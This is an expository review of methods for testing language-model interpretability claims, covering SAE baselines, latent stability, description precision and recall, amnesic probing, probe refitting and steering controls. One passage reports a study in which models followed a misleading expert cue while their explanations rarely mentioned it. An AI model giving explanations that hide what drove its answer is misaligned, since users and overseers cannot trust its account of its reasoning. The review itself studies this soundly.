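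| 0.80 | 36% | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Korznikov and colleagues note that probing and editing scores stay stable as the soft-freezing threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.80, and take this as a sign that these tests are insensitive. But freeing the first 10% of the squared length closes 62% of the gap in explained variance between the frozen and the trained decoder, and three quarters of the gap in editing. A small learned part evidently improves both a great deal, so the soft-frozen results are poor evidence that learning is unnecessary. Probing, however, gets slightly worse when the directions can move a little, and only full training improves on random directions.

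The frozen encoder is the proper null model for this interpretability score, because descriptions depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Most latents in the frozen-encoder baseline scored 0.7 or less. A frozen decoder is not a null model for interpretability either, since both decoder baselines fully train the encoder.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the differences were significant across three training runs. The fully trained SAE did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Tests based on three runs have little power, so the non-significant results do not establish that the scores are equal.

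The experiments support the narrower conclusion that good scores on probing and editing do not prove on their own that an SAE has found the network's features, because an SAE whose decoder directions are largely or entirely random can also score well. This is a criticism of the tests, and Korznikov and colleagues say they do not mean it as a verdict against SAEs. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE design and reporting the gap on each score separately.

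### How much difference the scores can detect

Small gaps may also reflect noise in the tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the standard tests five times on one unchanged SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, so any variation came from the tests. Chanin used this variation to calculate the smallest difference between scores from two single runs that a researcher can trust, which was 0.035 for probing with one latent, 0.016 for automated interpretability and 0.004 for the editing score.

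By that standard, the 0.029 gap in probing between the frozen decoder and the trained SAE on Gemma is too small to detect in a single run. A newer version of the probing test uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and can detect differences of 0.004, so it could probably show whether the gap is real. These thresholds cover only the noise in the test, and retraining an SAE adds more noise.

Chanin also tested whether probing scores reflect how well an SAE recovers the true features, using artificial data with 16,384 known features and 35 SAEs of varying quality. For features that the SAEs had room to represent, probing accuracy rose with the quality of the decoder directions, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87. But SAEs with nearly the same score could still differ considerably in the features they had learned. When the probes used 16 latents, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 at detecting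 single features, while the average match between an SAE's directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin's positive control was an SAE built by hand from the true features. Another common test, which measures how well an SAE can remove a misleading correlation from a probe, ranked this perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones, and Chanin advises against using it. Automated interpretability and the editing benchmark need real text or a real language model, so nobody has checked them against known features in this way.

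### SAE probes against ordinary probes

A researcher who wants to detect a known concept could also skip the SAE and train an ordinary linear probe on the activations. Chanin reports that in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025), probes on SAE latents did worse than plain logistic regression when labels were scarce, when some labels were wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data. According to Chanin, a team at Google DeepMind found similar results on a safety-related probing task.

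Latents can't add information to the activation, and they lose whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. But if one latent already represents the concept, a probe should need only a few examples to find it and should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Any advantage should therefore appear when labels are scarce or wrong, or when the test data differ from the training data.

The result weakens the case for using SAEs to detect concepts that researchers can already label. It provides little evidence about how useful SAEs are for finding concepts that nobody has labelled, where ordinary probes aren't an alternative because they need labels for training.

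### Do the same latents appear again?

If a latent reflects something in the network, it should reappear when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random initialization. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which two such SAEs shared only about 30% of their latents.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and changed only the random starting weights. A latent reappears in another SAE if some decoder direction there has a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own. Over $N$ other SAEs, its reappearance rate is

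$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}.$$

The average return rate was about 0.75. About 52% of latents returned in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% returned in at most 5%. Longer training shrank the second group, but about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Paulo and Belrose's figure of 30% is probably lower partly because their stricter rule also requires the encoders to agree.

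Checking whether latents reappear across SAEs can distinguish trained networks from random ones when automated descriptions may not. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, even though automated descriptions could still score highly. One possible reason is that a random network may encode little except the identity of each token. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, too many for 16,384 latents to cover individually, so each SAE may group them differently.

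Stable and unstable latents also differ within the trained network. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable latents are active less often. Descriptions of unstable latents also contained the word "substring" more often than descriptions of stable ones (39% versus 11%) and the word "phrase" less often (4% versus 32%).

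But an unstable latent can still reflect a real feature. When several real features lie in one plane, many different sets of directions in that plane can reconstruct the activations about equally well, so each SAE may learn a different set. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 80 real features in general directions and 20 in a shared plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but the 20 only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable latents of different SAEs likewise occupied similar regions of the activation space.

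Stability doesn't prove that a feature is meaningful either. Principal component analysis returns the same directions every time it is run on the same data, whether or not those directions correspond to anything. In the GPT-2 experiments, ReLU SAEs were the most stable, with up to 81% of their latents stable, but they reconstructed the activations less well than TopK SAEs with a similar number of active latents.

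### What changes with more training data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of data instead of the random start. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They paired each latent with one in the reference twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent has a counterpart if both pairings agree, and it is shared if both cosines also exceed 0.7. For Gemma-2-2B, the percentages were:

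| Training tokens | ReLU, counterpart | ReLU, shared | BatchTopK, counterpart | BatchTopK, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76.2 | 28.4 | 66.6 | 2.2 |
| 25 million | 83.1 | 41.1 | 80.2 | 16.9 |
| 50 million | 85.3 | 47.3 | 83.5 | 28.9 |

The usual scores changed much less. In one ReLU configuration, increasing the training data from 5 million to 500 million tokens raised the average description score only from 0.703 to 0.712 and probing accuracy from 0.756 to 0.805. Two SAEs can therefore perform similarly on these tests while most of their latents differ. In one low-similarity pair, the latent from the SAE trained on 5 million tokens responded to the word "average", while its counterpart in the reference SAE responded to mathematical formatting. In a high-similarity pair, both latents responded to comparatives such as those followed by "than".

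Even the counterpart figures may be too high. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same number in both SAEs (1507 in both, for example). With thousands of latents, this is very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights. A shared start creates agreement unrelated to learning. If two decoder directions each keep a cosine of $c$ with the same starting direction and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is $c^2$. With $c = 0.8$, the limit in the soft-frozen baseline, that gives 0.64, just below the 0.7 that counts as shared. The average decoder cosine for BatchTopK at 5 million tokens was 0.454, which would require a $c$ of only 0.67. To rule this out, researchers should change the random start as well as the data.

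Even within a single SAE, a latent can also become inactive when a text is reworded. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked whether latents in TopK SAEs for GPT-2 stayed active. The share of rare latents that stayed active fell from 64.5% to 49.7% as $k$, the number of active latents per token, rose from 32 to 128, even though reconstruction improved. Rare latents often barely rank among the $k$ largest values, so a small change in the activation can push them out.

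## Does the description of a feature hold on new text?

Latents and clusters come without names, so a person or a language model usually names each one after what its top-activating texts have in common.

A description based on the texts where a latent is most active can be wrong. If a latent is active on 5,000 sentences and the reader sees only the top twenty, all twenty may be rave reviews while most of the other 4,980 are something else. If the corpus contains only film reviews, a latent that responds to any praise looks the same as one that responds only to praise of films. People can also often find a pattern in a list of sentences when the pattern is only there by chance.

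In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider descriptions based on example texts superficial. They add a latent's decoder direction to a language model's activations and train the model's later layers to describe that direction in words. These descriptions still need testing on new text, because the encoder, not the decoder, determines when a latent is active.

### One BERT neuron with several meanings

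In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how much a feature's description can depend on the corpus. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. For each sentence, they stored the final-layer activation of a special token that BERT places at the start. They then picked single neurons (single numbers in that activation) and read the ten sentences with the highest values in each corpus.

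The Quora sentences that activated neuron 221 most were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking objects out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these corpora would have confidently given the neuron a wrong description.

To see how common this was, two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences. They knew which corpus each set came from, but not whether it contained top sentences or random ones.

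| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest values of a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) |
| Highest scores along a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) |
| At random | 29 | 4 (14%) |

The low rate for random sentences shows that the top sentences usually share something, but random directions did as well as neurons, so a pattern in the top ten is no evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four corpora. But the counts for the separate corpora add up to only 25, so it is unclear how many neurons this average covers.

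"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" suggests that annotators sometimes imagine patterns, but it also gives two geometric reasons why a direction can seem to have a different meaning in each corpus. BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction often come from the same neighbourhood and resemble each other. The four corpora also occupy different regions of the activation space, so the sentences furthest along a direction come from a different neighbourhood in each corpus.

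Ten sentences will rank highest for a feature in any corpus, even one that lacks the feature. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared pairs of corpora, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, the highest activation in one corpus was lower than the tenth highest in the other. Researchers should therefore compare the activations as well as the sentences.

Some directions did keep their meaning across corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each corpus into five groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one group to the next. Within a single corpus, 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed this trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four corpora, which is far more than chance would produce but a small fraction of the rate in any single corpus.

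### A procedure for testing a description

A description is a prediction about which texts will activate the feature, and researchers can test it like any other prediction:

1. Write the description from one sample of text, including texts with weak and moderate activations.
2. Fix the description and the value that counts as "active", then predict activations on a second sample from a different corpus.
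3. Add near misses, which share the feature's typical words but not the meaning. For "praise", one might be "The superb fairywren is a small Australian bird."
4. Add paraphrases, which share the meaning but not the words, such as "I would happily watch it again tomorrow."
5. Count false alarms, where the feature is active but the description does not fit, and misses, where the description fits but the feature is inactive.

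As with clusters, the second sample needs new words as well as new sentences. In an experiment on the small model Gemma 3 270M, a researcher put ten concrete and ten abstract words into five sentence frames. 57 SAE latents were consistently more active on the concrete words in at least four of the frames. About 30% of these latents seemed to respond to incidental properties of the chosen words, and one apparently responded to the letter "m". Changing the frames could not reveal this because every frame used the same words.

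Two rates summarise the errors:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{active texts that fit the description}}{\text{all active texts}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{active texts that fit the description}}{\text{all texts that fit}}.$$

False alarms lower precision, and misses lower recall. In this invented example, a researcher has named a latent "praise" and tests it on 1,000 new sentences:

| Sentences | Number | Active |
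|---|---|---|
| Praise with "superb" or "wonderful" | 40 | 38 |
| Praise in other words | 160 | 2 |
| "Superb" or "wonderful" without praise | 10 | 4 |
| All others | 790 | 0 |

The latent is active on 44 sentences and 40 of them are praise, so its precision is 91%. But the sample contains 200 sentences of praise, so its recall is only 20%. Anyone who reads only the active sentences will see almost nothing but praise and none of the 160 misses. The description "the words 'superb' and 'wonderful'" fits much better, with a precision of 42/44, or 95%, and a recall of 42/50, or 84%.

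Precision also depends on the mix of sentences. The latent responds to 40% of the near misses, but there are only ten of them. With a hundred near misses and the same rate, the precision of "praise" would fall to 40/80, or 50%. Researchers should therefore report the results for near misses and paraphrases separately.

### False alarms and misses in practice

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 descriptions from the best 0.6%, all with an automated score of at least 0.8. Another language model wrote sentences containing words that fit each description, and Huang and colleagues searched a large corpus for sentences that activated the corresponding neuron.

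The neurons were active on only 64% of the sentences that fit their descriptions (recall), and only 50% of the sentences that activated them fit (precision). Huang and colleagues swap the two terms because they treat the description as the detector and the neuron as the truth. For example, a neuron described as responding to days of the week was inactive in a sentence about Thursday and active in one about Philadelphia. The descriptions were still informative, since their average F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56, compared with 0 for descriptions paired with random neurons.

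The automated scores had missed these errors because each came from just ten texts, five with the highest activations and five drawn at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description says "the years 2000 and 2001". If a share $q$ of the corpus contains "2001", the chance that the five random texts include at least one such case is

$$1-(1-q)^5 \approx 5q.$$

If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the test will catch the error about 0.5% of the time. A sample that deliberately includes "2001" will catch it immediately.

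Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for misses in SAE latents without using descriptions. They gave GPT-4.1-mini fifteen excerpts that activated a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and measured the share of new excerpts that activated the latent, which they call its sensitivity. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about a million latents, 1,347 of the latents they tested had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) activated on half or fewer of the new excerpts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

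The new excerpts might have been poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues ran a blind check. Annotators rated 79% of the excerpts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, and they gave the same rating to 83% of the real examples. Most of the failures were therefore due to the latents rather than poor excerpts. One known cause is absorption, in which a general latent such as "mathematics" stays inactive on a text about algebra because a more specific "algebra" latent is active instead. Absorption may partly explain why average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in SAEs with a million.

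Most latents passed, but the test excluded about 79% of those sampled from the million-latent SAE because they were too rare or were often inactive on shortened excerpts. The 6% may therefore be too low for the SAE as a whole.

### What a decoy test measures

A decoy test checks whether a feature's examples have anything in common. In an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a researcher grouped activations from one layer into 64 clusters, then split these repeatedly until there were 2,048. In each trial, a language-model judge saw two sets of twenty excerpts. One set held the most typical excerpts of a single cluster, and the decoy set held one excerpt from each of twenty different clusters. The judge picked out the real cluster about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With SAE latents instead of clusters, it was right about 79% of the time.

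With 500 trials for each, this gap is too large to be chance, but it does not show that clusters are more coherent than latents. At the 64-cluster level, each cluster had about 161,000 candidate excerpts, so the top twenty were the most typical 0.01%. The SAE had 65,536 latents with only about 39 candidates each, so the top twenty were roughly half of all the excerpts that activated the latent. The researcher suggests that these weaker examples confused the judge. A fair comparison would show the judge the same share of each feature's examples.

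A high score means that the excerpts share something a judge can recognise, but it doesn't show that the feature's name is correct, because the judge only has to choose a set. In the invented example, a judge would easily distinguish the "praise" latent's excerpts from a decoy, even though the name is wrong. A decoy test also can't detect misses, since it uses only texts that activate the feature, and it doesn't test whether the network uses the feature. Even a network with random weights can have a latent for a single word, and a judge would easily distinguish twenty excerpts containing that word from a decoy.

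### Inserting trigger words into unrelated text

Near misses matter most for ambitious descriptions. Several studies have reported that certain SAE latents represent reasoning, because those latents are more active on text in which a model works through a problem than on ordinary text. But reasoning text also contains many phrases such as "wait" and "let's break down". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these phrases alone activate the latents.

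For each model and layer, they selected the 100 latents that best separated written reasoning from general web text. They found the words and short phrases that activated each latent most and inserted a few of them, typically three words, into 64-token passages of web text. They measured the effect by Cohen's $d$, the rise in average activation divided by the standard deviation, and kept the largest effect from eight ways of inserting the words. The table shows how many of the 100 latents responded when the reasoning text came from a set of mathematics problems:

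| Model and layer | Large effect ($d \ge 0.8$) | Medium (0.5–0.8) | Small (0.2–0.5) | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27 | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 37 | 18 | 28 | 17 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 2 | 18 | 36 | 44 |

Across the main experiments, 45 to 90% of latents responded at least weakly. Large effects occurred in 23 to 66% of latents, but in only 1 to 8% of those in the two Gemma 2 models.

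The baseline was the same kind of text without insertions, so some of the effect may come from disrupting the passage. Inserting unrelated words of similar frequency would have been a better control. The size of the effect also depends on whether it is measured by the mean or the median. For layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, the inserted words raised mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for reasoning text.

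Ma and colleagues offer a reason why SAEs might favour such words. In their simplified model, every reasoning text has a cue such as "wait" with strength 1 along one direction. The rest of the reasoning also has a total strength of about 1, but it varies over 100 other directions. A sparsity penalty $\lambda$ shrinks each value by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller to zero. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue keeps a value of 0.8. The other values are typically about 0.1, so most of them become zero and only about 1.2% of their combined squared length survives. They assume that reasoning has no single direction of its own, so the model shows how the failure could arise, but not that it does.

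A latent that responds to "therefore" might still respond to reasoning expressed in other words. Ma and colleagues used a language model to write near misses and paraphrases for each of 248 latents that had passed the insertion test in the main experiments. A near miss counted if it produced more than half of the latent's highest activation on sample reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted if it produced less than 5% of that activation. The search stopped once three of each had counted, or after ten rounds of five attempts at each.

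One latent was active on reasoning that began with phrases such as "Initially, I need to examine the provided numbers", followed by a sum about stickers. It was not active on a plain statement of the same sum, but it was active on a description of someone stocking a break room "effectively" and "thoroughly". Ma and colleagues judged none of the 248 latents to be a genuine reasoning feature.

Three failures show that a description is not exact, but they do not give an error rate. The speed of the search is more informative. Among the latents for which Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds, about three quarters needed no more than two, or ten attempts at each kind of text. If a latent failed on only one attempt in ten, at least three failures in ten attempts would happen about 7% of the time. Most latents must therefore have failed much more often than that on these deliberately difficult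 texts, though their failure rates could be low on ordinary text.

Some of the counterexamples are debatable. In one supposedly non-reasoning text, the writer plans a critique of a novel step by step, which many people would call reasoning, and some paraphrases remove the deliberation along with the trigger words. A blind check like Tian and colleagues' would help. The procedure also needs a positive control, such as a latent for French text, which should stay active when French text is paraphrased in French but not activate on an English sentence with an occasional French word. Without one, a result of 0 out of 248 could arise partly because almost no latent can pass the test. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents selected in this way, since a model could represent reasoning across many latents.

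## How can we test whether the network uses the feature?

A description can fit every new text that activates a feature even if the network ignores the feature when it produces its output. Probes can recover a property that could not have helped the network with its task, as in the experiment that Belinkov describes. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, also trained comparison networks that could have used the property. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One network saw only sentences with the main verb in the past tense, while its comparison network saw equally many pairs with mixed tenses. Ravichander and colleagues then probed both networks for tense. They did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and the object. These are the probe accuracies, in percent, for a recurrent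 network that averages its activations over the sentence:

| Property | Varied in training | Constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Chance accuracy is 50%. The probe can't have succeeded by memorising words, because the relevant verbs and nouns in its test sentences did not appear in its training sentences. The training data may not have been perfectly uniform, since the automatic tense labels agreed with the probe's labels only 89% of the time.

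Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started the same kind of network from random vectors, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. They also built an artificial task in which the network compares the first letters of two strings. The letter "c" appears at random in half the strings and is irrelevant to the task. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, although less accurately in smaller networks.

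### Removing a property from the activations

If a network uses a property, removing it from the activations should make the output worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear probe to predict a property, removed the probe's directions from the activations, and repeated this until a new probe was at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited activations to BERT's output layer and measured how often it predicted the correct word.

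Removing anything from an activation can reduce accuracy, so the main control removes the same number of random directions. A second control checks whether the procedure removed more than the intended property. It appends a short vector encoding the correct label for that property to each stripped activation, then retrains the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the drop.

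Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly. The last three columns give its accuracy afterwards, in percent:

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Property removed | Random directions removed | Property removed, labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, fine tags | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
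| Part of speech, coarse tags | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Coarse part of speech gives the clearest positive result. Removing it lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 for random directions, and restoring the labels recovered the loss. Restored accuracy can exceed 94% because adding labels and retraining improves BERT by 3 to 4 points even when nothing is missing. Probes also detect phrase boundaries well, but removing them did not reduce accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have finished using them in earlier layers.

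The dependency result is much harder to interpret, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations leaves only 30, and the random control did almost as much damage.

In this experiment, BERT's input also included the word it had to predict, which makes the task close to copying. BERT was trained to predict hidden words. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while the random control lowered it to 57.3%. Phrase ends may therefore matter slightly for the task BERT was trained on.

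### Refitting the probe after one direction is removed

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that a network may still need a property even if removing the direction of a single probe leaves its output unchanged. Many studies remove only that direction and conclude from an unchanged output that the network does not need the property. Suppose an activation stores a property $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read $y$ perfectly from the second copy, and so can the network.

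Jiang trained five kinds of small network on three tasks with known intermediate states. In Parity, the network tracks whether the input so far contains an odd number of 1s. In $S_3$, it tracks the order of three objects through a series of rearrangements. In Dyck-2, it tracks how deeply brackets are nested. The networks were a transformer, two recurrent designs (LSTM and GRU), and Mamba and Mamba-2, which also update a running state as they process the input. Each had four layers and 128-dimensional activations, and Jiang trained every combination of task and design four times.

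After Jiang removed one direction, a new probe scored within 0.02 of the original probe in 58 of the 60 networks. Accuracy stayed at 1.000 for a transformer on Dyck-2 and went from 0.987 to 0.988 for Mamba on Parity.

Jiang then removed directions repeatedly, as in amnesic probing. The next table gives the share of each network's advantage over chance that disappeared, averaged over four training runs:

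| Task and network | Directions removed | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| $S_3$, transformer | 96 | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| Dyck-2, transformer | 32 | 0.829 | 0.038 |
| Dyck-2, transformer | 100 | 0.932 | 0.586 |

On Parity and $S_3$, removing many directions lowered performance by 78 to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and design. Removing a single direction had lowered it by at most 4.9%, which alone would have suggested that the networks did not need the information. In the Dyck-2 rows, the comparison with 32 of 128 directions removed is more informative than the one with 100 removed, because at 100 the random control also destroys much of the network's ability.

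The pattern also appeared in larger pretrained models that Jiang fine-tuned on Parity. Removing up to 256 of 768 dimensions eliminated 71% of Pythia-160M's advantage over chance and 89% of Mamba-130M's, while removing random directions eliminated less than 3%. In the same Mamba model, removing one direction had eliminated 0.02%. The activations varied no more along that direction than along a random one, so removing it barely changed them.

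These removals were often incomplete. For the LSTM on Parity, a new probe still scored 0.859 after 100 directions were removed. But in one Mamba run, removing 23 directions lowered a new probe's score to 0.514, almost exactly chance, and the network still solved the task. This is good evidence that this network did not need a linearly readable copy of parity at that layer, though a nonlinear copy could have survived.

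Jiang argues that a large drop in accuracy after removing one direction does not show that the network needs the property. On Dyck-2, removing one direction reduced accuracy by nearly a third, although a new probe could still recover the depth. The drop is still evidence that the network uses that direction, because removing random directions with about the same variance as the probe's direction never reduced accuracy by more than 0.4%.

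### The sentiment neuron

Redundancy also complicates a well-known claim about a single neuron. In 2017, Radford and colleagues reported that a recurrent language model trained on Amazon reviews had developed a "sentiment neuron", whose value alone was a strong predictor of a review's sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, reexamined it using the original model's weights. Their paper is undated, but its newest reference is from 2018. They trained classifiers on the model's final activation for four sets of reviews, and these are the accuracies in percent:

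| Neurons available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment neuron never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 points, and accuracy rose slightly on the Stanford data. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford data, each with 100 randomly chosen neurons, and most of them outperformed the sentiment neuron.

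The single neuron comes remarkably close to matching a hundred neurons, even though the comparison is uneven. To test whether the neuron is special, researchers should compare it with other single neurons. Donnelly and Roegiest also made this comparison and found that some of the other neurons rivalled it.

Their results show that the model stores sentiment in many places, but not whether it uses the neuron. They deleted the neuron from the classifier's input and trained a new classifier, which is equivalent to refitting a probe. They never ran the language model without the neuron. Testing whether the model uses the neuron would require changing the neuron's value while the model generates text.

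### Steering and its controls

Steering adds a feature to the activations instead of removing it. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Find a direction $v$ for the feature, for instance from a probe, and scale it to length 1.
2. While the model generates text, replace the activation $h$ at the chosen layers with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.
3. Have people or a classifier rate the output without knowing which text came from which condition. They should rate its fluency as well as the feature.
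4. Repeat this without steering, with random vectors of length $\alpha$, and with the direction of the most plausible rival feature.

The unsteered text is the baseline. Steering with random vectors of the same size shows how much any change that large alters the text, and steering with the rival feature's direction shows whether the tested feature's effect is specific to it.

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, steered Llama-3-70B-Instruct towards joy or anger. They took their directions from probes that distinguish pairs of emotions and added them at three layers while the model answered the prompt "Write one sentence." For each emotion, they either steered directly between anger and joy or combined two directions that pass through neutral text. Three people who did not know the conditions rated 80 sentences, 20 per condition,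 on scales from 1 to 10:

| Condition | Emotional tone (10 is most positive) | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Joy, direct | 7.88 | 8.68 |
| Joy, through neutral | 6.70 | 8.22 |
| Anger, direct | 1.07 | 2.47 |
| Anger, through neutral | 1.08 | 2.40 |

The raters agreed closely, with correlations of at least 0.94 on emotional tone. But all four conditions steered along emotion directions, and Choi and Weber report no comparison with unsteered sentences, random vectors or steering along a plain sentiment direction.

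Without unsteered sentences for comparison, we can't tell how much the joy directions changed the output. A chat model may well write a pleasant sentence when asked for any sentence, so the score of 7.88 could be close to the score without steering. The anger result is more convincing, because about 40% of the recognisable words in those outputs were expletives. Adding a random vector might make text incoherent but would be unlikely to fill it with swearing. Still, the text was barely intelligible, so random vectors of the same length are needed to measure how much of the incoherence would occur regardless of the vector's direction.

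The missing sentiment condition matters most for the claim about emotion. Khan and colleagues found that emotion directions in smaller models overlap heavily with sentiment. If raters only score text from negative to positive, their scores cannot distinguish anger from general negativity. A stricter experiment would steer towards anger, fear and sadness and ask raters which emotion each sentence expresses.

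### Why the type of random direction matters

A direction drawn uniformly at random is a weak control because most such directions have little to do with how the activations normally vary. If $v$ has length 1 and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the variance along $v$ is $v^\top \Sigma v$. For uniformly random directions in $d$ dimensions, its average is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[v^\top \Sigma v\right] = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{d},$$

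where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance.

Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions, ten with a variance of 100 and the rest with a variance of 1. A random direction then has a variance of about 2, but a probe direction within the ten has a variance of 100, so removing the random direction changes the activations far less. In steering, the two vectors can have the same length, but on average only 1% of the random vector's squared length lies in the ten high-variance dimensions, and later layers may hardly respond to the rest. In most of Jiang's networks, the probe direction carried tens of times as much activity as a random one.

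A covariance-matched direction is a better control. The researcher draws a vector from a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma$ and scales it to length 1. In the example, such a direction typically has a variance of about 50. This control doesn't account for how the feature's direction was found. The fitting procedure can favour influential directions even when its labels are meaningless. To test for this, the researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the whole fitting procedure and intervenes along the resulting direction.

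Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, compared the two controls in a study of how language models explain their own answers. Each prompt contained a multiple-choice question and a sentence saying that an expert had chosen one of the wrong options. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the models still used the cue when they generated the explanations.

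For each question, Eftekharizadeh recorded the activation with a cue naming option $X$ and again with a cue naming another wrong option, $X'$. From these pairs he estimated an effect $\beta$ for each option, which gave the direction

$$v = \frac{\beta_{X'} - \beta_X}{\lVert \beta_{X'} - \beta_X \rVert}.$$

The estimated effects explained 94 to 97% of the variation in the differences on held-out questions, so the cue was easy to read. He then removed this direction from the activation at the end of the question and measured the change in the model's predictions just before the explanation began. An effect of 1 would equal the effect of changing the cue itself.

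Llama-3.2-3B showed the largest effect, 0.0028, which exceeded that of the covariance-matched direction in all three repetitions, each with new random controls. But directions fitted to shuffled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of it. Eftekharizadeh had decided in advance that a result would pass only if controls reproduced reliably less than half of the effect, so this result failed. Researchers using only the covariance-matched control would have missed the failure.

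The shuffled-label control is stricter than the covariance-matched one because its direction combines only real differences between prompts with different cues. It therefore captures any general disturbance that a new cue causes, whereas a covariance-matched direction can reflect anything that varies between questions, such as their topic.

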